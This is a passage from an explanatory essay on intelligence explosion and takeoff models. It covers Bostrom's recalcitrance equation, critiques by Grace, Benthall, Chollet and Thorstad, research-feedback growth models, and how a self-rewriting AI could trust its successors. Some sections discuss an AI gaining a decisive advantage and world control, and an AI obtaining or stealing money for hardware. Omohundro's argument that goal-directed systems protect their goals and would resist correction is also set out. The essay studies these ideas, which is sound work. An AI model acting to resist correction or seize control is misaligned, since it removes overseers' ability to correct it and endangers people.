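The equation yields predictions only when combined with assumptions about how O and R change. Bostrom called it "merely qualitative" because he had no units for any of the three quantities. If an AI improved more slowly than expected, one could always attribute this to high recalcitrance. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the biggest problem with the book's argument is how briefly Bostrom discusses what intelligence is.

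### Two worked cases and Bostrom's example

Suppose an AI supplies all of its own optimization power, so that O = I, and starts at I = 1. If recalcitrance is constant at 24, then dI/dt = I/24 and I = e^(t/24), where t is the time in months. The AI's intelligence grows exponentially, doubling about every 17 months.

If recalcitrance instead falls as the AI improves, so that R = 24/I, then dI/dt = I²/24 and I = 1/(1 − t/24). As the AI becomes more intelligent, it both applies more effort and achieves more with each unit of effort. The first doubling takes twelve months, the second six and the third three.

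In Bostrom's example, people supply a constant amount of optimization power, c, before the crossover, and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. He chose that rate to match Moore's Law combined with advances in software. Constant effort produces steady doubling only if recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, so he set R = 1/I. At the crossover, the AI supplies as much effort as the people do, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18.

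The table shows intelligence as a multiple of its starting level. Month 0 in the last column is the crossover.

| Month | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| 12 | 1.65 | 2 | 3.85 |
| 18 | 2.12 | 4 | infinite |
| 21 | 2.40 | 8 | – |
| 24 | 2.72 | infinite | – |

The first two columns differ by only 4 percent after six months, so early measurements might not show which curve an AI was following. Bostrom offered his example only as an illustration and expected physical limits to stop such growth before it became infinite.

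The example also depends on his assumption that past effort was roughly constant, although the chip industry had kept raising its spending. If effort had doubled every 18 months along with capacity, the same record would imply constant recalcitrance. The crossover would still speed up progress, but intelligence would not become infinite in a finite time.

### Why recalcitrance might be low

Bostrom thought most ways of raising intelligence face high recalcitrance. Better diet helps mainly people who are malnourished. Organisations put enormous effort into becoming more efficient, yet humanity's total capacity grows by perhaps a couple of percent a year. He gave several reasons why a machine near human level might be easier to improve.

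Researchers might have everything they need except one key insight. When they found it, the AI could jump from below human level to far above it. An AI might also contain two problem-solving systems, one specialised and one general. Outside observers would not see the general system improving while its answers were still worse than the specialised system's. Once the general system overtook the specialised one, the AI's overall performance would suddenly start to climb.

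A content overhang is a store of existing knowledge that an AI becomes able to use. Bostrom imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer. Its speed and memory would make up for its ignorance, so it would roughly equal an adult at solving problems. Within weeks it could master everything in the Library of Congress and would then know far more than any person.

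A hardware overhang exists if there is already enough computing power to run many copies of a new AI, or to run it very fast. Bostrom estimated that a project whose AI ran on one personal computer could expand it by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. An AI that needed a supercomputer would be much more expensive to expand. He thought an algorithm overhang, meaning improvements that people had designed in advance, was less likely.

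### Why optimization power might rise

A takeoff could be quick even if recalcitrance stayed constant or rose slightly, as long as optimization power grew fast enough. Bostrom expected it to grow in two phases. At first people would do most of the work, and might still design every change. A machine that matched a human would attract more researchers, money and computers. After the crossover, when the system did most of the work itself, each gain in its ability would add to the effort behind the next one. Bostrom called this second phase "strong recursive self-improvement". He thought the doubling time might be as short as seconds in some scenarios if the improvements were in software, while growth that required new factories would take longer.

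### From a fast takeoff to a single power

A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough to achieve "complete world domination". It could use that lead to form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a dominant AI or a democratic world government.

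To judge how large a lead might be, Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies, including the atomic bomb and satellite launches. The second superpower trailed the first by about one to 60 months. A fast takeoff would probably be over before a rival could start its own, whereas several projects could go through a slow one at the same time. The three-month lead that Raschka measured in December 2026 is near the bottom of the historical range.

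A moderate takeoff could still produce one winner. Bostrom imagined two projects, six months apart, that each need nine months to get from the human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

Recursive self-improvement alone doesn't make a small lead decisive, because the effect of the lead depends heavily on recalcitrance. Suppose that, in the worked cases, a second AI follows the first on the same curve, six months behind. If recalcitrance is constant, the leader is always 28 percent more capable than its rival. If recalcitrance falls, the leader is twice as capable in month 18, three times as capable in month 21 and seven times as capable in month 23.

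Bostrom acknowledged that imitators could hold a leader back, as Hanson had argued. But a rival that fell too far behind might no longer understand what it was trying to copy. Once an AI ran its own project, it would also have no discontented employees to take its secrets elsewhere, though Bostrom expected the usual leaks until then.

A project might also decline to use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power between 1945 and 1949, and it did not force the rest of the world to submit. Bostrom attributed such restraint partly to a dislike of large gambles and to uncertainty about the results. A state would not normally risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of expanding it tenfold. An AI might not share this aversion and might predict the outcome better, which is a reason not to count on its restraint. Whether it would seek control depends on its goals, which the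 growth equation does not describe.

### Grace: the overhangs happen once

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book in 2014. In *Superintelligence 6*, her post on this chapter and the discussion below it, she called the case for a faster takeoff "weak" but did not claim that the conclusion was false.

Her main objection to the overhangs was that developers would probably have used them up already. If a machine could read very quickly, she asked, why would it not have read most of the internet before reaching the human level? Developers would also have bought more computers earlier if computers were cheap and useful. Each overhang could be used only once, so it would not keep an explosion going.

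A reader replied that a machine below some threshold might be unable to use these resources, but conceded that the threshold would then need an explanation. The reader also suggested that a human-level AI could earn or steal money for more hardware, which would help a tiny project much more than a government one.

Language models support Grace's view of content, since they absorbed much of the internet while still far below human level at many tasks. Her objection is weaker for hardware. A company that has trained a model on a large cluster of chips can use the same chips to run many copies of it, and those copies become much more useful once they can do research.

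The importance of a single boost also depends on recalcitrance. Suppose an overhang immediately raises an AI's intelligence from 1 to 10. With constant recalcitrance, this saves about 55 months, but the AI's intelligence still doubles every 17 months. With R = 24/I, the time left before intelligence becomes infinite falls from 24 months to 2.4. Grace is right that a one-off gain can't sustain an explosion by itself, but it could greatly shorten one that was already going to happen.

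The argument therefore depends mostly on rising optimization power. Grace thought its most controversial assumption was that rapid progress before the crossover would either become explosive or soon bring the crossover about. Projects often attract more money and staff without coming to rival the rest of the world in producing what they need. She wanted numerical estimates of how much the effort would grow and how far away the crossover was.

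Grace used Google as an example. If its engineers spend 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, and Google makes searching 10 percent faster, they save 0.05 percent of their time. To approach the crossover, Google's products would have to do almost everything its employees needed. Grace also found that a jump in public funding for renewable energy around 1980 had surprisingly little visible effect on several measures of progress, though this was only one example and she had not investigated the reasons.

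Bostrom's defenders can answer that AI, unlike renewable energy technology, can do the research needed to improve itself. This explains why an AI project could reach a crossover when other projects do not, but it doesn't provide the numbers that Grace asked for.

### Benthall: prediction needs data and computing power

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), Sebastian Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, focused on recalcitrance and let it rise linearly with intelligence, as optimization power does. The two increases then largely cancel out, and intelligence grows at a nearly constant rate.

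For example, let O = I and R = 12 + 12I. Recalcitrance starts at 24, as in the earlier cases, but intelligence never rises by more than one unit a year. It takes about 11 years to reach 10 and about a thousand years to reach 1,000. With constant recalcitrance, it would reach 1,000 in under 14 years.

Bostrom's book discusses rising recalcitrance, including the tendency to make the easiest improvements first, although Benthall wrote that Bostrom had not mentioned it. They disagree about how steeply recalcitrance would rise. If recalcitrance were a thousand times lower throughout, even the AI in this example would reach 1,000 in about a year, which is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

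Benthall's more specific argument concerns prediction, which he regarded as an essential part of intelligence. An ideal reasoner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible explanations, and revises them by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Benthall listed four ways to predict better:

- The system can calculate the revised probabilities more accurately, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
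- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without using data.
- It can get better data, which requires contact with the world.

He concluded that an AI could not improve its predictions very far just by rewriting its algorithms. It would mainly need more hardware and data, which might become harder to find as it used up the convenient sources. He recommended that people worried about AI turn to policy on data storage and access. He called his reasoning "not a decisive argument" against an explosion.

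The limits are real, but they do not establish how much a system can improve before reaching them. Perfect calculation takes far too much computation for most practical problems, so better approximations could remain valuable for a long time. A system may also use a new method to extract more from the data it already has.

Benthall's claim about the prior holds for an ideal reasoner, but it is less of an obstacle for an AI building a successor. Human engineers use past experiments to design networks that learn more from the same examples. An AI could do the same, and its successor would in effect start with a better prior. In Benthall's terms this still counts as learning from data, so the AI would need to run experiments and have the chips to do so.

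Bostrom's model also doesn't require the AI to improve in isolation. He explicitly included buying hardware and reading existing text. Benthall's argument is therefore strongest against the idea of a program becoming superintelligent on a single computer within hours. If a company can buy chips and collect data, the argument depends on how quickly those supplies can grow.

### Bostrom's hedges and his position in 2026

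Bostrom wrote in his preface that many points in the book were "probably wrong". He expected a takeoff to be explosive and thought a slow one less likely than a fast or moderate one, but he did not rule it out. The first human-level machine might need expensive supercomputers that would be hard to build in greater numbers, and Moore's Law might have ended by then. He also admitted that nobody knew how hard it would be to improve the machine's software.

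Bostrom's view is more cautious than Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that a self-improving AI would almost certainly stall or explode. Bostrom's equation allows every speed in between, and he did not argue that intermediate speeds would require a narrow range of conditions. He also gave more weight to what people would do, since they supply most of the effort before the crossover and could choose to withhold it.

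Yudkowsky and Bostrom now disagree openly about policy. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, called for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considered only the interests of people alive today, who will die of ageing and disease if nothing changes. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

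The paper uses a single launch date to keep the mathematics simple. In a footnote, Bostrom says there may be no single launch, but a "more continuous and distributed process" of advances and deployments across the economy. That is closer to Hanson's view than to a takeoff within days. The proposed pause also requires people to still be in control once human-level AI exists. In the fast takeoff that Bostrom described in 2014, they would have to arrange the pause beforehand, because there would be no time once the takeoff had begun.

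## Diminishing returns and the conditions for runaway growth

Grace had wanted numbers that were missing from Bostrom's model. Yudkowsky had raised the same problem in 2013, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He considered an AI that uses its thinking to design better algorithms or obtain more and faster computers, and can then think more or better than before. He called this gain the return on "cognitive reinvestment" and asked whether it could be sustained over repeated rounds.

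He described three possible answers, using the number k he had borrowed from nuclear reactors. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". In many computing problems, each further gain takes exponentially more work, so w units of work might return only log(w). For 1,000 units, the return is about 6.908. If the AI adds that return to its work and tries again, it gets 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Companies could then build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that a million copies achieved little more than one.

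If k is slightly above 1, AIs gradually take over more of the economy's thinking and growth speeds up everywhere. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson. If k is far above 1, the first AI to earn a lasting return improves quickly by rewriting its software or acquiring servers, without waiting for new chip factories.

The calculation behind the fizzle includes only one batch of work. In Yudkowsky's 2008 equation, dy/dt = F(y), the AI keeps working year after year, so even logarithmic returns produce growth slightly faster than linear. Which of the three outcomes occurs depends on how quickly improvements get harder and how much extra research each improvement makes possible.

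### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already written down a loop of this kind. He used two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers. In the first equation, the same money adds more machine researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose A = 0.1733 so that the original community would halve the cost of computing every four years. A community twice as large would halve it every two years.

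If each year's spending could add a tenth of the original community at the starting prices, c would reach infinity in about 11 years. Solomonoff noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, but he still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in that time. He thought the main weakness was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling. Past declines had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

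His second equation also assumes that a given number of researchers always achieves the same percentage improvement, however advanced computers already are. Later critics of the intelligence explosion attacked this assumption.

### Chollet and the record of science

François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, assumed that discoveries lose value as a field ages. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each having a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another, and each spent a fixed amount of effort on the most valuable discoveries left. On average, the first researcher earned 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

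Chollet then imagined an AI that rewrites itself after every discovery. Each discovery speeds up the search for the next, but is worth less than the previous one by a constant factor. The AI's total knowledge therefore approaches a ceiling, and its speed levels off. Because its discoveries keep shrinking in value, its progress slows towards zero.

This conclusion assumes that there is a finite amount to discover about intelligence. Chollet conceded that progress could be exponential at first if there were many big discoveries to make. His simulation also only weakly supports the constant factor. The second researcher's impact is 61 percent below the first's, but the third's is only 21 percent below the second's. A constant factor would have left the third researcher with about 120 points.

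In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that civilisation is already a self-improving system. Scientists build on earlier scientists' tools and knowledge, and science employs ever more people, yet he judged its progress to be roughly linear. He expected any self-improving AI to run into similar bottlenecks. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

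Chollet had written that no complex real-world system keeps growing by a constant factor. Yudkowsky pointed to world economic output, which has grown roughly exponentially because people found ways around one shortage after another. He broadly agreed that recent science had been linear, but he blamed bureaucracy and the limits of human brains. Every new scientist must learn from nothing, whereas an AI can copy what another AI knows. Copying would remove one cause of slowing progress, but the remaining discoveries would still be harder to make than the earlier ones.

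Chollet also argued that if problem-solving ability depended mainly on the brain, the people with the highest IQs would already be solving problems nobody else could and taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people set no limit on what other designs could do. By Chollet's reasoning, the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket would show that no human could reach the Moon. Yudkowsky's reply defeats the argument from IQ but leaves open how hard it is to find better designs.

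Chollet and Yudkowsky's most useful disagreement for measuring the self-improvement loop was about what holds AI research back. Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky guessed that progress might become 50 times as fast if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster but they could do no new physical experiments. He thought that computers a thousand times faster, with the researchers unchanged, would probably speed it up by a factor of five at most. He had no data for either number, but someone could in principle measure both.

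### Do ideas get harder to find?

Economists have measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. As Thorstad reports, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that chipmakers had kept Moore's Law going from 1971 to 2014 by using far more labour and capital as the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. Pharmaceutical research has also become less productive. A billion dollars of it, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

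Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. He argues that the growing difficulty comes from the problem rather than the researchers, so replacing people with AIs will not remove it. Even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

He gives four further reasons for doubt:

- A claim of sustained explosive growth is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence.
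- A single process that nobody can speed up may hold back all the others.
- Chips are running into limits of energy, capital and atomic size.
- Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on many measures of performance.

Growth that looks explosive can also subside. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population to infinity by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations instead projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

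Falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out runaway growth, because the number of AI researchers could grow faster than ideas become harder to find. In the chip industry, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Over those 43 years, the doublings multiplied the number of transistors by about three million. If computers had been doing the research, and their output had risen with the number of transistors, the industry would have gained far more research capacity than it needed. Real chip research also requires factories and physical experiments, so this is not a forecast, but it shows why the rise in difficulty has to be compared with the rise in research capacity. Thorstad himself notes that many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns.

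His argument about performance depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have gained roughly the same number of Elo points, the standard chess rating, each time their computing power was multiplied by a given factor. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, measured by the odds of winning. If a program gains 400 points each decade, its odds against a fixed opponent increase tenfold each decade. The same progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds. The relevant measure for recursive self-improvement is how much the gain helps with further AI research, which chess ratings do not show.

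### The condition for runaway growth

Recent models make this comparison with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In models of AI research, A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and the constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because people working on a problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so its role is similar to that of Bostrom's recalcitrance.

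Now suppose that AIs do all the research. If C is the computing power available to run them, the amount of AI labour is L = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth runs away if λ is greater than β, because r is then greater than 1.

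If λ = 0.6, each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers and raises their combined output by a factor of 1.52. If β = 0.4, the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides this factor by 1.32, so the growth rate rises by 15 percent with each doubling, and r = 1.2. If β = 0.8, the difficulty divides it by 1.74, so the growth rate falls by 13 percent with each doubling, and r = 0.8. The table shows how many years efficiency would take to reach various multiples of its starting level if the first doubling took one year.

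| Multiple of starting efficiency | β = 0.4, r = 1.2 | β = 0.6, r = 1 | β = 0.8, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.2 | 20 | 100 |
| Infinity | 7.7 | never | never |

The cases diverge slowly. Even in the last column, where growth never runs away, efficiency rises tenfold in under four years. Finding that r is below 1 would therefore not be enough to dismiss concerns about the speed of AI progress.

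Solomonoff's second equation corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0. In an afterthought to his article, he argued that the payoff would be even higher, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas much better than separate scientists can. Yudkowsky guessed that a thousandfold increase in thinking speed would make progress 50 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.57 if one treats faster researchers like additional ones.

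Ord notes that this model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AIs become cheaper to run and more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### What past progress implies

Researchers can tell whether λ or β is larger by estimating their ratio, without measuring each separately. When software improves at a steady percentage rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must be just offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For chips, the figures above give a ratio of about five.

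Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies of software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) both estimate that past progress in software and AI algorithms would not sustain an acceleration without additional feedback. In terms of Jones's equation, β is greater than zero, so a fixed number of researchers would make smaller and smaller percentage gains.

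In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson then considered what would happen once AI did the research. They found that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, which puts λ above β and r above 1. However, they used the number of human researchers as a stand-in for research effort, and AI companies have also been buying those researchers many more chips. If the extra chips caused some of the improvement, the same record is weaker evidence of what additional AI researchers could achieve on their own.

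The estimates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect for large models also vary, from a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency each year to a tenfold gain. They differ partly because some cover only pretraining and others cover the whole process of building a model. If research effort roughly triples each year, the lowest estimate gives a ratio of 0.83 and the highest gives 2.1. The available data are therefore consistent with either a slowing growth rate or runaway growth.

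### The shortage of chips for experiments

The equation for r assumes that more AI researchers can always do more research. But they have to test their ideas, and most tests require training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10 percent to the final training of its products.

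If researchers can replace experiments with careful thought, a fixed supply of chips will slow them only a little, but if every idea needs a large experiment, additional researchers will mostly wait for computing time. In that second case, λ falls as the number of AI researchers rises, and r could start at 1.2 and drop below 1 within a few doublings. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace experimental computing power, using changes in the relative prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive.

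AI researchers could run smaller experiments, but some improvements may appear only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays at 10, capability rises with A until A reaches 10, then stays at 100. They also consider software with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If both parts initially use the same amount of computing power, perfecting one only halves the total needed. Self-improvement would then produce a "growth spurt" and stall until AI learned to improve the other part.

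More chips would relieve these shortages, and an AI company whose products improve earns more money to buy them. This adds a second feedback loop, through revenue. It is slower than the software loop because somebody has to build the chips and the power stations to run them.

### Generation time

Even if r stays above 1, the conclusion that growth reaches infinity by a certain date depends on treating improvement as continuous. The equation dA/dt = kA^r assumes that every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a company has to train a new model before that model can do any research. In August 2026, Ord showed that this delay changes the result. He calls the time it takes to complete one loop the "generation time".

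Suppose a system's ability starts at 1, and each year it increases by the square of its current level. After one year the ability is 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than three million. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year. If the steps stay 12 months apart, ability never reaches infinity, whatever rule sets their size, because only a finite number of steps happen before any date and each adds a finite amount.

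Ability can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many generations fit into that time. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into 24 months. Ability would then reach infinity even if each generation added only one point, but the tenth generation would have to take about 17 hours and the twentieth about a minute. Generation times must shrink quickly enough. If the nth generation takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), the times approach zero but their sum grows without limit, so ability never reaches infinity in a finite time.

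Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it plausible that growth would be exponential at first, while people set the pace, and that the growth rate would then climb as AI took over the research and each generation took less time. Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would continue at a faster but constant exponential rate, then level off as the room for improvement ran out.

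Fermi's reactor shows how much the delay matters. Yudkowsky explained in 2013 that its intensity took two minutes to double because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, when the products of earlier fissions broke down. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay in part of the loop gave Fermi time to control the reaction.

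In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reached a compatible result with a different model. He divides the boost that a small improvement gives to later research by the rate at which research gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, the effects of the improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. More chips and researchers can speed up that growth only to a point. With a ratio of 1.5 and a 12-month cycle, the effects can grow by at most 50 percent a year, however much a company spends. Cutting the cycle to six months would raise the limit to 125 percent.

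Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can form a self-amplifying loop together even when none has one alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a ratio of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Growth at either one would die out in isolation, but the combined ratio is 1.1. Improvements that leak between competitors, as Hanson describes, could therefore produce runaway growth across a whole industry.

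### Is the loop strong enough now?

The equation for r applies once AI does all the research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the loop was already strong enough while people still did much of the work. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

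- how much research effort raises software efficiency, which they put at 1 percent for each additional 1 percent of effort
- how much efficiency raises the index, which comes to about 0.065 points for each 1 percent
- how much one more point on the index raises research productivity

For the loop to sustain itself, the extra 0.065 points must raise research productivity by at least the 1 percent that started the round, so each full point must raise it by about 15 percent. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

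To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold of 15 percent, at which they would have become about nine times as productive.

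A loop of this strength still amplifies progress. At 9 percent per point, each round produces a little under 60 percent of the gain that started it, so in this model the total levels off at about 2.4 times the original gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, since it is based on what people said about their own work. A survey of technical workers by METR, a group that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2 to 4 percent per point. Individual engineers' productivity also tends to rise more than the output of a laboratory that is short of chips.

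Other uncertainties point the opposite way. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year of progress, and the benefit of each point seems to be rising. If the first eight points had each added 3 percent, the last eight would each have needed to add more than 15 percent to reach a fourfold gain. The loop could then have passed the threshold while the average stayed below it. The threshold itself would fall to about 7 percent if software efficiency were growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. It would rise if research effort were growing faster than assumed. That is possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

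Passing the threshold would show that progress could accelerate at that moment without more people or chips, but the acceleration might not last. Ord warns that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because returns may change later. The acceleration might also be limited to work that computers can check easily, such as programming and mathematics.

AI companies hold most of the data that would narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and chips, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report another figure, the generation time.

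## How a machine could trust its own rewrites

Growth models usually assume that each new system is better than the last. An AI that rewrites itself has to judge whether this is true before it hands control to the new version. A mistake can be hard to undo, because the new version will make all the later judgements. If a rewrite damages the part of the program that evaluates changes, the damaged part will evaluate the next change. If a rewrite alters the AI's goals, every later version will pursue the altered goals and treat them as correct.

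Small risks also add up. Suppose an AI rewrites itself 1,000 times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a serious error that no later version corrects. The chance of getting through all 1,000 safely is only about 37 percent. If the risk is one in a million each time, that chance rises to about 99.9 percent. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares such errors to mutations in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). Errors that do no immediate harm are hard to detect, and they may build up over generations until the program breaks down or misjudges its successors.

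### Why a system would protect its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost any system with goals would try to improve itself and to keep its goals unchanged, because it would judge each possible change by the goals it already has. A machine whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible might consider two rewrites, one that would make it better at designing factories and another that would make it value staples instead. It would accept the first because that leads to more paperclips, and reject the second because that leads to fewer. After the second rewrite it would approve of the change, but it has to decide beforehand, while its goal is still to make paperclips.

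Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to make their goals precise. In his conference talk, reproduced in Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he described a chess program whose owners also want it to play draughts. The program needs a way to weigh one game against the other. Economists represent such trade-offs with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is.

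He allowed for exceptions, and blackmail may create one. An agent might better achieve its present goals by rewriting itself never to give in to threats, as long as potential blackmailers could see that it had done so.

An AI's tendency to protect its goals would help people if those goals were good, because later versions would share them, but it would lead the AI to resist correction if the goals were wrong. In either case, even with a reason to preserve its goals, the AI would still need a method for telling which rewrites preserve them.

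### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed such a method. His theoretical machine, which he named after the logician Kurt Gödel, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works in four steps:

1. The initial program has two parts. One deals with the outside world by any ordinary method, however poor, and the other searches for proofs.
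2. The programmers supply axioms, formal statements that the machine takes as true. The axioms describe how the hardware behaves, what the initial program is, what anyone knows about the environment and what computation costs. They also state the goal as a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
3. The proof searcher runs many small programs that generate proofs. It is looking for a piece of new code together with a proof that switching to this code now would bring higher utility than leaving the program as it is.
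4. When the searcher finds such a pair, it checks that there is still time to act and hands control to the new code, which may replace anything in the program, including the proof searcher.

The machine only has to prove which of two utilities is higher, not calculate either exactly. Schmidhuber thought it might be easy to prove, for example, that doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines is worth the short time needed to install the change. The machine could even change its utility function if it proved that the change was better according to the old one. A rewrite could also be better without making the machine more intelligent. If the greatest reward came from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine might delete its proof searcher to save time.

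Schmidhuber proved that every such rewrite is "globally optimal" relative to the utility function, the axioms and the current proof searcher. Keeping the current program includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof that switching now is better also shows that switching is better than waiting. The result does not mean that the new program is the best possible one, or that the axioms are true. If the axioms left out a fault in the hardware, a valid proof could lead the machine to make a harmful change.

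The theorem also leaves open how long the machine will take to find a proof. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-generating programs according to the probability it assigns each, and longer programs get less. If a program with probability P would find the proof in f steps, the whole search takes on the order of f/P steps. For a program 100 binary digits long, P might be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Even if that program needed only one step, a computer performing a billion billion steps a second could take tens of thousands of years to find the proof. Schmidhuber pointed out that the machine could rewrite its searcher to remove such delays, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that rewrite.

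The machine would miss some useful rewrites however long it searched. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and Schmidhuber accepted that his machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove. The design has seen little practical use mainly because nobody has axioms from which to prove whether a realistic change would help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI that writes code, which may help one model and confuse another, depending on the model's training and the task.

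### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Even a machine with excellent axioms would have trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does. Yudkowsky and the researcher Marcello Herreshoff identified this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), which models agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

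For example, an agent controls the gates of a dam. It opens a gate only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that this will not flood the town. It is considering a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent cannot work out in advance every gate that the successor will open, because an agent that could predict a more intelligent one in detail would already be as intelligent. Benja Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after Vinge, in a paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced. The agent therefore has to argue in general terms:

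1. The successor will open a gate only if T proves that opening it is safe.
2. If T proves that opening a gate is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every gate that the successor opens will be safe to open.

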